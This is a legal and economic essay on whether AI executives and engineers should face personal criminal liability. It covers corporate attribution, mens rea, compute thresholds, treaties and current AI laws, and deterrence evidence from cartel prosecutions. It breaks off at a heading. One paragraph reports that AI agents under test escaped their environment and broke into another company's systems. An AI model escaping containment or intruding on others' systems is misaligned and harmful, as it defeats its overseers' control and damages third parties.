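# Personal criminal liability of executives and engineers for AI violations

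## What it means to hold individuals criminally liable for AI violations

Individual criminal liability means that the state charges, convicts and punishes a person, such as a chief executive or an engineer. Under corporate criminal liability, the state convicts the company itself, which it cannot imprison and so normally fines. The same event can lead to both. If a legislature has made it a crime to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model above a certain size, and a company trains one, prosecutors could in principle charge the company, the people who made the training happen, or all of them.

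People who favor personal liability claim that threatening individuals with punishment deters AI violations better than fining companies does. The claim is plausible, but it holds only if investigators can trace a violation to particular people and those people fear prison more than they want the model built. Either condition may fail in this industry.

### Convicting a company and convicting a person

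A corporation has no mind, so courts need a rule for attributing a person's act and state of mind to it. Under the American rule, *respondeat superior* (Latin for "let the master answer"), a company is guilty of a crime that an employee commits within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. The Supreme Court established this rule in 1909 in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States*. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a criminal liability guide for lawyers who deal with AI, recounts the case. Prosecutors had charged both the railroad and its assistant traffic manager over illegal rebates to favored shippers. The railroad objected that it should not answer for an employee's crime, but the Court disagreed, reasoning that corporations act only through their agents.

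The rule is very broad. As the former lawyer Darryl Slabe notes in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (2026), a company can be guilty even if the employee was junior, and however good its safeguards were. So if one engineer knowingly launched an illegal training run to help the employer beat a competitor, a US court could convict the employer even though its leadership had forbidden the run. English law is narrower and requires that a senior manager committed the offense while acting within the scope of their authority. A corporate conviction sends nobody to prison, but it does affect people indirectly. Shareholders lose money and officers lose standing, and a court can put the company on probation and order it to build a compliance program.

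The law attributes an engineer's crime to the company but does not extend the company's guilt to its chief executive. To convict the chief executive, prosecutors ordinarily have to prove that the executive personally did something the law forbids, or failed to do something it requires, with the state of mind that the offense specifies. They can also charge someone who did not carry out the crime with aiding and abetting it or conspiring to commit it. Just Security stresses that these charges are demanding: aiding and abetting requires taking an active step to help and wanting the crime to succeed, and conspiracy requires joining an agreement to commit it. Knowing about a colleague's crime and doing nothing is generally not enough.

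American law has one important exception, the responsible corporate officer doctrine. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943) and *United States v. Park* (1975), both about food and drug law, the Supreme Court upheld convictions of senior officers for violations that their employees had committed. Prosecutors did not have to show that the officer took part in the violation or knew about it. An officer could avoid liability by showing that he was powerless to prevent it. The doctrine covers a limited class of public-welfare laws, and no AI statute automatically falls under it.

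Prosecutors partly decide who faces criminal charges. After a fuel-tank fire in a Ford Pinto killed three people, Indiana prosecutors charged Ford itself with reckless homicide, on the theory that its executives knew of the design flaw and put cost savings first. The jury acquitted the company. After a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors found "no basis for criminal liability" on the company's part and charged neither Uber nor its engineers. They charged the backup driver, who had been distracted by a streaming device and who pleaded guilty. A legislature that wants to hold executives liable for AI violations therefore has to do more than authorize the punishment of individuals, because the easiest person to convict may be the one operating the system.

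### The levels of fault

Lawyers call the mental element of a crime *mens rea*, or state of mind. The standard American definitions come largely from the Model Penal Code, a template that the American Law Institute published in 1962, though federal statutes use their own vocabulary and courts do not read the words the same way everywhere. Suppose a law forbids anyone to train an AI model with more than a fixed amount of computation. The levels, from most to least blameworthy, would then look like this:

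- **Intent or willfulness.** The person means to do what the law forbids and, in the usual federal sense of "willfully", knows that it is unlawful. A chief executive reads legal advice that the planned run would break the limit, and orders it anyway.
- **Knowledge.** The person is aware of the facts, whether or not they know the law. An engineer watches the total pass the legal figure without ever having heard that there is a limit.
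- **Recklessness.** The person is aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and disregards it. A head of research sees a forecast with a one-in-three chance of overshooting and starts the run with no automatic cutoff.
- **Negligence.** The person misses a risk that a reasonable person in the same position would have noticed. A manager forgets to add an earlier stage of training to the total.
- **Strict liability.** The prosecution need not prove any fault. A meter that everyone had good reason to trust gives a false reading, the run goes over, and the person responsible for it is guilty all the same.

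Courts treat willful blindness as knowledge, so a manager who strongly suspects that the run is over the limit and tells the team to stop sending the usage logs is treated as knowing that it is. Slabe points out that the Supreme Court mostly tolerates crimes without fault only where the law protects public welfare or regulates business and the penalties are light. A long prison sentence for a faultless mistake would conflict with that approach.

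Most ordinary federal crimes require knowledge. Some regulatory crimes require willfulness, including export control violations such as smuggling AI chips.

Existing criminal law gives prosecutors little to use against AI developers, mainly because it is hard to prove a developer's state of mind. Modern AI models behave unpredictably, so prosecutors would struggle to show that the developer knew a particular harm was coming. Just Security illustrates how strong the facts may have to be with *People v. Knoller*, a California case about a woman whose dogs killed a neighbor after about 30 earlier incidents and repeated warnings. By analogy, a charge would probably have little chance unless the developer had ignored credible and specific warnings of serious harm.

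Under a compute limit, the crime would be complete when a training run exceeded the limit, whether or not the model ever hurt anyone. The prosecution would have to prove what the defendant knew about the amount of compute used, which is much easier than proving what someone foresaw about the behavior of a model that did not yet exist.

### Officers, managers and engineers

The board of directors appoints officers to run the company or a major part of it. Officers include the chief executive, the chief financial officer, the general counsel, and often a chief scientist or chief technology officer. Directors supervise the officers and need not be officers themselves. A manager directs other people's work or controls a budget without being an officer. In an AI company, this could be the head of pretraining (the first and usually largest stage of training) or the person who allocates chips to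 research teams. Engineers, who here include research scientists, write the code and start and monitor the training runs, but they usually do not decide how large a run will be.

Job titles are a poor guide to criminal liability, because courts look at the authority a person had and what they did with it. Several leading AI companies give much of their technical staff the same title, "member of technical staff", whether they have just joined or lead a large project. The three groups also tend to know different things. An engineer may see the exact count but not the legal advice, which may go to an officer who never looks at the count.

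### Compute limits and how to count operations

A compute limit is a legal cap on the computation used to train an AI model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each of which is a single arithmetic step by a computer. Legislators and regulators like this measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts, while nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do. However, compute is only a rough proxy for capability.

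The most direct way to count uses the hardware:

*FLOP = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of capacity used × seconds*

Suppose a training run uses 50,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 (a thousand trillion) operations per second, but uses only 40 percent of that capacity because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. The cluster then performs 2 × 10^19 operations per second and reaches 10^26 operations after 5 million seconds, or about 58 days. The share of capacity is the least certain of these figures. If it were 30 percent, the same 58 days would produce only 7.5 × 10^25 operations, while 50 percent would produce 1.25 × 10^26. Two honest engineers could therefore disagree about whether the run exceeded a limit of 10^26 operations.

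The other method estimates compute from the size of the model and its training data. A common rule of thumb for language models is to multiply the number of parameters (adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data, then by six. A model with 500 billion parameters, trained on 34 trillion tokens, would take about 1.02 × 10^26 operations. The European Commission accepts both methods, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. Neither method is fully reliable. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, discusses the difficulty of estimating compute for complex architectures and of verifying training runs, including undeclared ones.

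The total also depends on which computation counts. A training run often has several stages, which different teams may carry out. Under California's frontier AI statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, the total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The EU guidelines also count the generation of synthetic training data, which the California definition does not mention. The same model could therefore have different totals in the two jurisdictions, and that difference could decide the case of a defendant facing prison.

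### Why a treaty needs an implementing law

If governments agree on a compute limit by treaty, the treaty would bind the states that join it, but on its own it would usually not make anyone at an AI company criminally liable. That would usually require an implementing law, a national statute that makes the treaty's obligations binding on people and companies under a country's jurisdiction. In Britain, a treaty does not change domestic law until Parliament legislates. In the United States, courts can apply some treaties directly, but the Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that others have no domestic force until Congress passes a statute. In either case, federal prosecutors need a statute to charge a crime.

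The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is the clearest precedent. It requires each member state to ban individuals and companies from doing what the treaty bans governments from doing, and to enforce the ban with criminal penalties. Congress passed a law to do this in 1998, and US prosecutors charge people under that law, not under the convention. A few treaties do apply to individuals directly, notably the one that created the International Criminal Court, which tries people for genocide and war crimes. An AI treaty on the usual model would leave each country to write its own offense, so the required state of mind and the length of the sentence could differ between countries unless the treaty fixed them.

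### Where the law stands in December 2026

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on the most powerful AI models that focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. The European Union's AI Act covers similar ground. These laws use compute thresholds to trigger duties. In California and New York, training with more than 10^26 operations makes a model a "frontier model", and its developer must then publish certain documents and report serious incidents. In the EU, training with more than 10^25 operations creates a presumption that the model poses systemic risk, which the company can contest, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains. Exceeding these thresholds is not an offense under the California, New York or EU law,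 and a developer that meets the requirements may train well past them.

The penalties are sums of money:

| Law | Who pays | Maximum penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | $1 million per violation | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | The same group | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
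| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of frontier models | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Takes effect January 1, 2027; some duties start in 2028 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers of the models | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Commission can fine since August 2, 2026 |
| EU AI Act, prohibited practices | Whoever breaks the prohibition | €35 million or, for a business, 7 percent of worldwide turnover if that is higher | In force |

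The New York figures come from the amended text on the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* page, and the Illinois figures come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The EU figures come from the European Commission's *Article 101* and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*. The starting date for the Commission's powers comes from WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

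The American maximums used to be much higher. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York lawmakers cut theirs from $10 million and $30 million, and a California Legislature analysis of SB 53 records a cut from $10 million to $1 million. For a company that just meets the $500 million revenue test, $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue, and it is a smaller share for a larger company, whereas the EU's maximum of 3 percent yields a larger fine as the company grows.

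These laws penalize almost only companies. The EU definition of a provider includes natural persons, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 101* shows, so someone who developed and released a model alone could face a fine. New York's definition of a "person" also includes individuals, but its main penalties apply to developers above a revenue threshold, which in practice means companies. None of the listed penalties makes an executive or engineer liable for an employer's violation. The penalties are also civil or administrative, so they carry no criminal conviction or prison term. EU member states write their own penalty rules for much of the AI Act and could go further.

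General criminal law applies to everyone who works in AI, and prosecutors have used it against individuals accused of smuggling chips or stealing trade secrets. They have been less willing to treat development itself as a crime. Matthew Galeotti, then acting head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division, said in August 2025 that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime". He was speaking about digital assets, but added that the law is technology-neutral.

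Individual criminal liability for AI violations became a political issue after AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Slabe argues that a human who did the same would have committed a series of crimes, but that no offense squarely fits what happened, because *respondeat superior* requires a human employee with a guilty mind and the intruders were software. *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the incident the "responsibility of the OpenAI management" while rejecting a liability shield for AI companies, though he did not call for charges. Around the end of September, several senators from both parties went further and pressed for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced AI, according to Law360's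 *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Proposals that would make the leaders of AI companies criminally liable include the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, where superintelligence means AI that would far exceed humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

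## Why fines on the company may not be enough

A fine larger than what a company gains from breaking a compute limit gives it a strong reason to make its staff comply. But the company may be unable to pay a fine that large, or unable to control the employee who breaks the law. The case for punishing individuals as well starts from these two problems.

The underlying theory comes from the economist Gary Becker. In *Crime and Punishment* (1974; first published in 1968), he assumed that people break the law when they expect to gain more from it than from any lawful use of their time and resources. The expected punishment deters them, and it is roughly the probability of punishment multiplied by its severity. For example, a 10 percent chance of a $1 million fine has an expected cost of $100,000.

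Becker mostly wanted fines to make offenders pay for the harm they cause. When some offenders escape conviction, the fine has to exceed the harm to make up for them. A company that gained more than the harm it did would break the rule and pay the fine, which Becker saw as an advantage where the conduct benefited society on balance. But governments that agree on a compute limit presumably want nobody to exceed it, even a company willing to pay for the harm. They need a fine whose expected cost is greater than the company's gain.

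### When the company cannot pay

Suppose a company expects to gain $1 billion from an illegal training run and sees a 10 percent chance of being caught and fined. The expected cost of the fine is a tenth of its amount, so the fine must exceed $10 billion to deter the company. If the company can pay only $4 billion, a fine can deter it only if the chance of being caught and fined is above 25 percent.

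A fine large enough to deter a crime can be more than the company is able to pay, a problem that the law professor John Coffee named the deterrence trap in *No Soul to Damn* (1981). In his example, a company worth $10 million can gain $1 million from a crime, with an 8 percent risk of being caught. Deterring it would take a fine of $12.5 million, which is more than the company has. Raising the maximum fine to $50 million would not add deterrence, because a $12.5 million fine would already ruin the company. Borrowing would not help much, because banks are reluctant to lend a newly convicted company money to pay a penalty.

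Coffee thought that detection rates for most corporate crimes were low. Victims often do not know they were harmed, and a violation inside one company is easier to hide than a price-fixing scheme among dozens of companies. Both points would apply to an illegal training run, although the chips and electricity it needs are harder to hide than a falsified safety report.

The maximum penalties in current AI laws are too low for this example, even if the company could pay more. Under the EU's 3 percent cap, a fine could reach $10 billion only for a company with turnover above about $333 billion. California's $1 million maximum would not deter anyone from seeking a $1 billion gain, even if detection were certain. Segerson and Tietenberg (1992) describe prison as a possible second-best solution when legal caps or a person's limited assets keep fines too low. But a legislature can raise a cap, so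 a low cap is a weaker reason for prison than a company's inability to pay.

Very large fines also hurt people who had nothing to do with the crime. Coffee traced the cost from shareholders to creditors, then to workers who lose their jobs and customers who pay higher prices. Judges know this and tend to be lenient. In the American electrical equipment price-fixing conspiracy of the 1950s, the average corporate fine was $16,550, and General Electric's total of $437,500 was about 0.1 percent of its profit. A judge who could impose a $10 billion fine on an AI company might well hesitate if the company warned that it would have to close.

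Coffee's own solution was an "equity fine" rather than prison. The company would issue new shares and give them to a fund for crime victims. A company's market value is usually much larger than its cash, so the state could take more without forcing layoffs. Managers would also lose money on their stock options, and a large block of shares for sale would expose them to a hostile takeover. An equity fine could suit an AI company with a high market value but little spare cash, though the state still could not take more than the company is worth.

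### What a company can do to its own staff

Even a company that can pay for all the harm it causes may be unable to make its employees careful. It can dismiss them, but they may find other jobs. It can also sue them, but it can't recover more than they own. Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*, showed how much these limits matter when a company is liable for an accident.

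In the paper's example, an accident would cause $500,000 of harm. Its probability is 4 percent if an employee is careless and 1 percent if the employee takes care. Taking care costs the employee $2,000 but cuts the expected harm by $15,000, so it is clearly worthwhile for society. The most the company can do after an accident is withhold the employee's pay of about $32,000. Taking care reduces the chance of losing that pay by 3 percentage points, which is worth only about $970 to the employee, so the employee is better off being careless. If the state also fines the employee $100,000 after an accident, the employee stands to lose about $133,000. The same 3-point reduction is then worth about $4,000, which is more than the $2,000 cost of taking care.

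The company also benefits, because accidents become rarer. It has to pay higher wages to make up for the risk of a fine, but its total cost per employee still falls from $50,000 to $38,000. Polinsky and Shavell would lower this to $37,000 by subtracting the employee's fine from what the company owes, so that together the company and the employee pay exactly the cost of the harm.

They argue for prison only where a fine that takes everything the employee owns is still too small. In 1993 they thought that even top executives, except perhaps at very large corporations, were unlikely to be worth several million dollars. Some founders of AI companies are billionaires, so the state could fine them far more, which weakens the argument for imprisoning them unless the harm the limit is meant to prevent is larger still. Becker also preferred fines where offenders could afford them, because a fine moves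 money from one party to another, while prison requires guards and buildings and takes up the prisoner's working life.

Polinsky and Shavell also concluded that the company should pay for harm regardless of fault, while the state should punish employees only if they failed to take reasonable care. Employees then have a strong reason to take care, because doing so spares them punishment. If they all do, the threat of prison has worked without anyone being imprisoned. The argument is weaker if courts make mistakes. An engineer who fears being convicted despite having been careful might refuse to work on lawful training runs near the limit, particularly when honest estimates of the same run can differ by a quarter or more.

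### The manager's calculation

Polinsky and Shavell's employees cause accidents, whereas a manager may break a compute limit on purpose. On Becker's theory, the threat of prison deters such a manager when

*p × s × v > b*

Here *p* is the chance of going to prison, *s* is the sentence in years, *v* is the amount the manager would pay to avoid one year in prison, and *b* is the manager's personal gain from the violation.

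Suppose the manager would gain $20 million in bonuses and stock, and the sentence is five years. If the chance of punishment is 10 percent, the expected prison time is half a year, so *v* must exceed $40 million for the threat to work. If the chance is 50 percent, the expected time is two and a half years, and *v* need only exceed $8 million. Many rich executives might pay $8 million to avoid a year in prison, but far fewer would pay $40 million. Becker noted that a given sentence costs high earners more because they lose more income while in prison. He also noted that they have more reason to spend on lawyers, which lowers *p*.

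The calculation leaves out disgrace and the loss of a career, which may be the worst part of a conviction for many white-collar offenders. If avoiding those were worth another $20 million to the manager, the two thresholds would fall to $36 million and $4 million.

Coffee gave two reasons why individuals are easier to deter than companies. First, the manager usually receives only a small part of the company's gain, which in these examples is $20 million out of $1 billion, or 2 percent. Second, the threat of prison does not depend on what the offender can pay.

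In the formula, a longer sentence deters as much as a proportionally higher chance of punishment. A 25-year sentence with a 10 percent chance of punishment gives the same $8 million threshold as a five-year sentence with a 50 percent chance. In practice the longer sentence probably deters less, because most people care less about a year in prison two decades from now than about one next year. Few legislatures would also set a 25-year sentence for exceeding a technical limit. Becker pointed out that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when punishments are very severe, in which case raising *s* lowers *p*.

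Deterrence also depends on attitudes to risk. Becker showed that people who like taking risks respond more to the certainty of punishment than to its severity, while cautious people respond more to severity. Founders of AI companies are probably more comfortable with risk than most people. Coffee cited experiments in which business people made riskier decisions in small groups than alone, perhaps because groups are more optimistic about their chances. If AI executives do like taking risks, a legislature that doubles the maximum sentence without paying for more investigators may achieve very little.

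The manager's chance of punishment is also lower than the company's. Suppose investigators detect half of all illegal runs and identify the responsible manager in half of those cases, and 40 percent of the identified managers are convicted and imprisoned. The manager then has a 10 percent chance of going to prison, while the company has a 50 percent chance of being caught. Detecting illegal runs is therefore not enough to make the threat of prison credible to managers.

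The other side of the inequality can be larger than it looks, because a manager may also lose something by obeying the law. Coffee imagined a manager who can secure an important arms sale by paying a bribe. Conviction would be three times as bad for him as losing his job, but he has a 25 percent chance of being convicted if he pays and a 75 percent chance of losing his job if he refuses, so the expected losses are equal. A head of pretraining who expects to be replaced if the next model falls behind a competitor's would be in a similar position, and keeping the job counts toward *b*. Motives other than money also count, and people who think they are deciding the future of civilization may have a *b* that no realistic sentence outweighs.

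### Why the company must also be liable

If only individuals were liable, senior managers could blame a subordinate for every violation and keep demanding the results that led to it. Coffee therefore wanted prosecutors to pursue both the company and the individual, often with the same evidence and at the same trial.

Another reason, given in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997), is that companies can often find wrongdoers more easily than the government can. An AI company's own systems hold the records of who requested the chips and who approved the run. A company that monitors its staff, investigates suspicions and reports what it finds raises *p* for all its managers.

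However, simply fining the company for each violation can discourage it from monitoring its employees. In Arlen and Kraakman's example, without monitoring, five employees break the law and the authorities detect one violation in five, so the company expects to pay one fine. With monitoring, only three employees break the law, but the authorities detect half of the violations because the company's own records expose them. The company now expects to pay one and a half fines, plus the cost of monitoring. It is better off not monitoring, and a larger fine widens the gap. For a manager who would gain $20 million from a violation and serve five years in prison if caught, raising the chance of detection from one in five to one in two would lower the required *v* from $20 million to $8 million. A badly designed corporate fine could therefore weaken the threat against individuals. Hamdani and Klement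 similarly found that very harsh penalties on professional firms, such as accounting firms, might discourage them from monitoring for misconduct.

Arlen and Kraakman proposed setting a high penalty and reducing it substantially for companies that monitor, investigate and report. These companies would still pay something when an employee breaks the law, so they would have a reason to prevent violations as well as uncover them. But a court would have to decide what monitoring is adequate, which is difficult. This may be easier for a compute limit than for most corporate crimes, since a statute could require automatic logs and a cutoff, and an inspector could check that both exist.

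### Indemnity and insurance

Companies often promise to cover their executives' legal costs and fines, which is called indemnification, and many also buy insurance for them. If the company repays an executive's fine, the state has in effect fined the company and faces the same problem of what the company can afford. No company or insurer can serve someone else's prison sentence, which is one of the strongest arguments for prison over personal fines.

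The law already limits these arrangements. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, lets a company cover an officer's criminal fine only if the officer acted in good faith and had no reasonable cause to believe the conduct was unlawful. Insurance policies for directors and officers commonly pay for the defense but exclude deliberate crimes once a final court ruling has established them. The US Foreign Corrupt Practices Act forbids companies from paying the fines it imposes on their officers and employees. A compute law could include the same rule.

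Polinsky and Shavell would allow indemnity as long as the company's liability and the employee's add up to the full harm, since the company would then bear the cost of any carelessness its promise to indemnify encouraged. But that condition fails in the deterrence trap, where the company cannot pay for the full harm or a legal cap means it does not have to.

A company may also be able to compensate a manager for risking prison. A manager who faces a 50 percent chance of five years, and who would pay $10 million to avoid each year in prison, has an expected loss of $25 million. A company that hopes to gain $1 billion could offer a $30 million bonus and still expect a large profit. It would have to disguise the purpose of the payment, because an open agreement would be evidence of a conspiracy. Arlen and Kraakman reasoned that a company has no motive to compensate employees for the risk of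 punishment when its own liability makes the crime unprofitable. Threatening individuals therefore works best when the company also expects to lose money from the crime.

### Whether companies can discipline staff more cheaply

Economists of the Chicago School, who generally favor market incentives over direct regulation, have argued that the state should punish the company and let it discipline its employees. The company already supervises them and can usually dismiss someone on suspicion, without proving guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Arlen and Kraakman accepted that companies can sometimes identify and penalize wrongdoers more cheaply than the government can. AI companies may be especially able to penalize employees who receive much of their pay in stock that the company can cancel. An engineer may fear the near-certain loss of $5 million in stock more than a small chance of prison.

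Coffee replied that a company will use this power only if it loses more from the violation than it gains. Otherwise it may dismiss the person who was caught but see them as unlucky, and it has little reason to supervise anyone else more closely. He also found almost no evidence that large companies discipline their most senior people. Dismissal is also a limited threat, especially if a competitor would soon hire the same researcher.

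The Chicago argument is therefore strongest when an engineer or manager breaks the limit against the company's wishes, provided the company itself faces a serious penalty. It is much weaker when the chief executive orders the run, because the people who would have to impose discipline either wanted the violation or report to the person who did.

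## What prosecuting executives has achieved in other industries

Executives probably do fear prison, as people who want them prosecuted often point out, and the evidence from other industries is strongest on this point. The evidence is much weaker on whether the threat of prison changes what companies do. A manager who fears prison may still break the law if getting caught seems unlikely. Even where prosecutions improve a company's conduct, a large fine might have done the same, and almost nobody has compared prison with fines directly.

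### What the systematic reviews found

*What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) combined 80 results from 58 studies of corporate crime in a meta-analysis, which converts the results of different studies to a common scale and averages them. It grouped the studies by whether the government had passed a law, punished offenders, regulated the industry (through inspections, for example) or combined several of these. Neither laws nor punishment had a significant effect alone. Regulation reduced offending by companies, though not in every comparison. Only the combinations consistently reduced offending by both companies and individuals.

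*Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014), an earlier review by the same team, counted both actual offenses by people or companies and offenses that people said they would commit in a hypothetical situation. Punishment included fines and probation as well as prison, so the averages do not isolate the effect of imprisonment. In the table, a correlation of zero means no relationship with offending, and a positive one means less offending.

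| What the government did | Whose offending | Number of results | Average correlation | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment alone | Individuals | 11 | 0.03 | −0.08 to 0.14 |
| Punishment alone | Companies | 10 | 0.08 | −0.02 to 0.18 |
| Several measures together | Individuals | 5 | 0.10 | 0.00 to 0.19 |
| Several measures together | Companies | 6 | 0.11 | 0.01 to 0.22 |

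The confidence intervals for punishment alone include zero, so chance could explain those results. The results for the combined measures are just statistically significant, but the effect is small, with a correlation of 0.11 that accounts for about 1 percent of the variation in offending. That correlation is barely larger than the 0.08 for punishing companies alone, and the intervals overlap almost completely. The evidence for mixed enforcement is therefore a little more consistent than the evidence for punishment, but it does not prove that mixed enforcement works better.

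The true effects may be smaller still. Simpson and colleagues found that older studies usually showed more deterrence, as did studies of punishment that were not experiments or did not control for other influences. John Braithwaite (2016), in *In Search of Donald Campbell*, praised the later review as diligent but noted that most of its tests had limits. In its evidence map, 3ie, an organization that assesses research on public policy, rates confidence in Schell-Busey and colleagues as low and in Simpson and colleagues as high, so the 2014 figures are probably safer to use. Schell-Busey, Rorie and Simpson (2020) planned an update in *Protocol for corporate crime deterrence*, which 3ie lists as ongoing.

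### What managers say they would do

Sally Simpson, who led the 2014 review, has also studied deterrence with vignettes. Respondents read a short story about a manager who has an opportunity to break the law, then say how likely they would be to break it in the manager's place. The researchers randomly vary details, such as whether a superior ordered the act, so differences in the answers are probably due to those details.

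In a 1996 study, Raymond Paternoster and Sally Simpson gave business-school students stories about price-fixing, bribery, falsified sales figures and illegal emissions, and asked how likely they would be to get caught if they did the same and how bad the consequences would be. Students who thought the act was seriously wrong had little intention of committing it, whatever the punishment. The threat of punishment mainly affected the others. Many engineers may not feel that exceeding a compute limit, which is a new technical rule, is wrong in the way that bribery is, so the law would have to rely more on the threat of punishment.

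People face no consequences for their answers on paper, and they may overstate how law-abiding they are. Simpson and colleagues found that studies using self-reports generally showed more deterrence than studies using official records. They also noted that official records miss undiscovered offenses, so neither kind of data is clearly better.

In 1991, Braithwaite and Toni Makkai compared what 410 chief executives of Australian nursing homes expected to happen if they broke the rules with how well their homes actually complied. Expected punishment made little difference to compliance, though there was some sign that the perceived chance of detection by the government did.

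### Prison for price-fixing

Price-fixing provides better evidence of prison's effects, because American courts have regularly imprisoned executives for it. The offenders form a cartel, in which competitors secretly agree on prices or divide up customers.

Until 1974 price-fixing was a misdemeanor with a maximum sentence of one year in prison, which judges almost never imposed, according to *Review of Criminal Penalties and Collateral Consequences for Antitrust and Related Violations*. The maximum is now ten years. Only 39 percent of individual antitrust offenders went to prison before federal sentencing guidelines took effect in 1987, according to *Antitrust Sentencing*. The average sentence rose from 8 months in the 1990s to 31 months in 2007, according to the US Department of Justice's *Chart Showing Incarceration Trends* (2015). *Plea Negotiations and Sentencing* gives an average of 24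 months for 2010 to 2015.

The number of people facing charges has since fallen. The US Department of Justice's *Antitrust Division Workload Statistics* show that the division charged 82 people in fiscal year 2011 and 15 in 2019. The figures for the ten years to 2024 come from the US Department of Justice's *Antitrust Division Workload Statistics FY 2015–2024*:

| Fiscal year | People charged | People sentenced | People sent to prison | Average days in prison |
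|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 66 | 15 | 12 | 402 |
| 2016 | 52 | 36 | 22 | 330 |
| 2017 | 27 | 52 | 30 | 262 |
| 2018 | 28 | 59 | 21 | 285 |
| 2019 | 15 | 25 | 22 | 179 |
| 2020 | 22 | 14 | 7 | 449 |
| 2021 | 29 | 6 | 0 | none |
| 2022 | 31 | 7 | 2 | 456 |
| 2023 | 22 | 32 | 21 | 447 |
| 2024 | 20 | 14 | 5 | 150 |

Over the decade, 142 of the 260 people sentenced went to prison, for an average of about ten months. The ten-year maximum is therefore a poor guide to a convicted executive's likely sentence.

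Prosecutors are confident that these sentences work. Daniel Glad, the acting head of criminal antitrust enforcement, said that "prison changes behavior" in *Acting Deputy Assistant Attorney General Daniel Glad Delivers Keynote* (2026), but he cited no study. He also reported that total prison days rose by more than 1,200 percent in fiscal year 2025. The 2024 total was only about 750 days, so the 2025 total was roughly 10,000, close to the 9,400 days of 2023.

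It is hard to establish whether cartels have become rarer, because nobody knows how many there are. The economist Joseph Harrington points out in *Developing More Vigorous Anti Cartel Enforcement by Promoting Deterrence* (2022) that researchers can observe convicted cartels but not deterred ones. Suppose there are 200 cartels and prosecutors convict 30 of them in one year, then convict only 15 cartels in a later year. Convictions would fall this way if the number of cartels had halved and prosecutors still caught 15 percent of them, but also if there were still 200 cartels and prosecutors caught only 7.5 percent.

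The US Antitrust Division filed 60 criminal cases in 2015 and only 20 in 2024. That fall may not mean that fewer companies were fixing prices, because the division opened 70 grand jury investigations in 2024, compared with 21 in 2015, so prosecutors evidently still had suspects.

In 2009, the economist Nathan Miller partly got around the problem by studying cartel discoveries in the period around 1993, when the division expanded its leniency program. The program grants immunity to the first cartel member to confess. Discoveries rose at first and then fell below their earlier level, as one would expect if the program exposed existing cartels and then discouraged new ones. The threat of prison makes immunity more valuable to executives, so it may explain part of this effect, but the study cannot show how much.

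Antitrust officials also report that some international cartels fixed prices in other countries but left out the United States, and that the executives involved said they feared American prisons. Defendants often offer to pay a larger fine for less prison time, but hardly ever the reverse. These offers are probably the best evidence that executives fear prison, and the cartels' avoidance of the United States suggests that the fear sometimes changes conduct. However, the accounts come from prosecutors, who have an interest in believing that their work deters crime. Researchers outside government have been more skeptical. An Australian study, whose abstract was posted by the law professor Daniel Sokol, called the empirical case for criminalizing cartels "thin" and questioned regulators' claims about deterrence.

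### How often prosecutors charge individuals

The credibility of a threat of prison depends on how often prosecutors have carried it out. In *The Corporate Criminal as Scapegoat* (2015), the law professor Brandon Garrett examined 306 deferred and non-prosecution agreements that US prosecutors made with companies from 2001 to 2014. In these agreements, the company accepts responsibility and usually pays a penalty and promises reforms, but avoids a conviction. Prosecutors charged individuals at only 104 of the companies (34 percent), although under American law a company can be guilty only if an employee committed a crime.

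Prosecutors charged 414 people, mostly middle managers. Only 26 were chief executives, so a chief executive faced charges in at most 26 settlements, fewer than one in eleven.

Of the 414 people prosecuted, 266 pleaded guilty and 42 lost at trial, but 52 had their charges dismissed before trial and 11 were acquitted. Appeal courts later reversed nine convictions. Garrett calculated that 15 percent of the cases failed, a rate he called far higher than usual for federal white-collar crime. Of the 308 convicted, only 128 went to jail, for an average of 40 months.

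That is fewer than one person jailed for every two settlements, even though the government had already caught these companies and they had typically promised to cooperate. Investigators also miss some violations, so *p* in the previous section's inequality looks low for most managers and lower still for chief executives.

Garrett's main explanation is that any one person's intent is hard to prove when many people contributed to a decision. Prosecutors also depend on the company's internal investigation, and the senior people who negotiate the settlement can steer blame toward their subordinates. *The Metamorphosis of Corporate Criminal Prosecutions* (Garrett, 2016) cites General Motors, which settled a case over concealed vehicle defects that killed more than a hundred people, while prosecutors charged none of its employees.

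He does not conclude that prosecutors should charge individuals instead of companies. Only a company can pay very large fines and change its own procedures. But his book *Too Big to Jail* found corporate settlements largely ineffective, according to The New York Review of Books.

### Upper Big Branch

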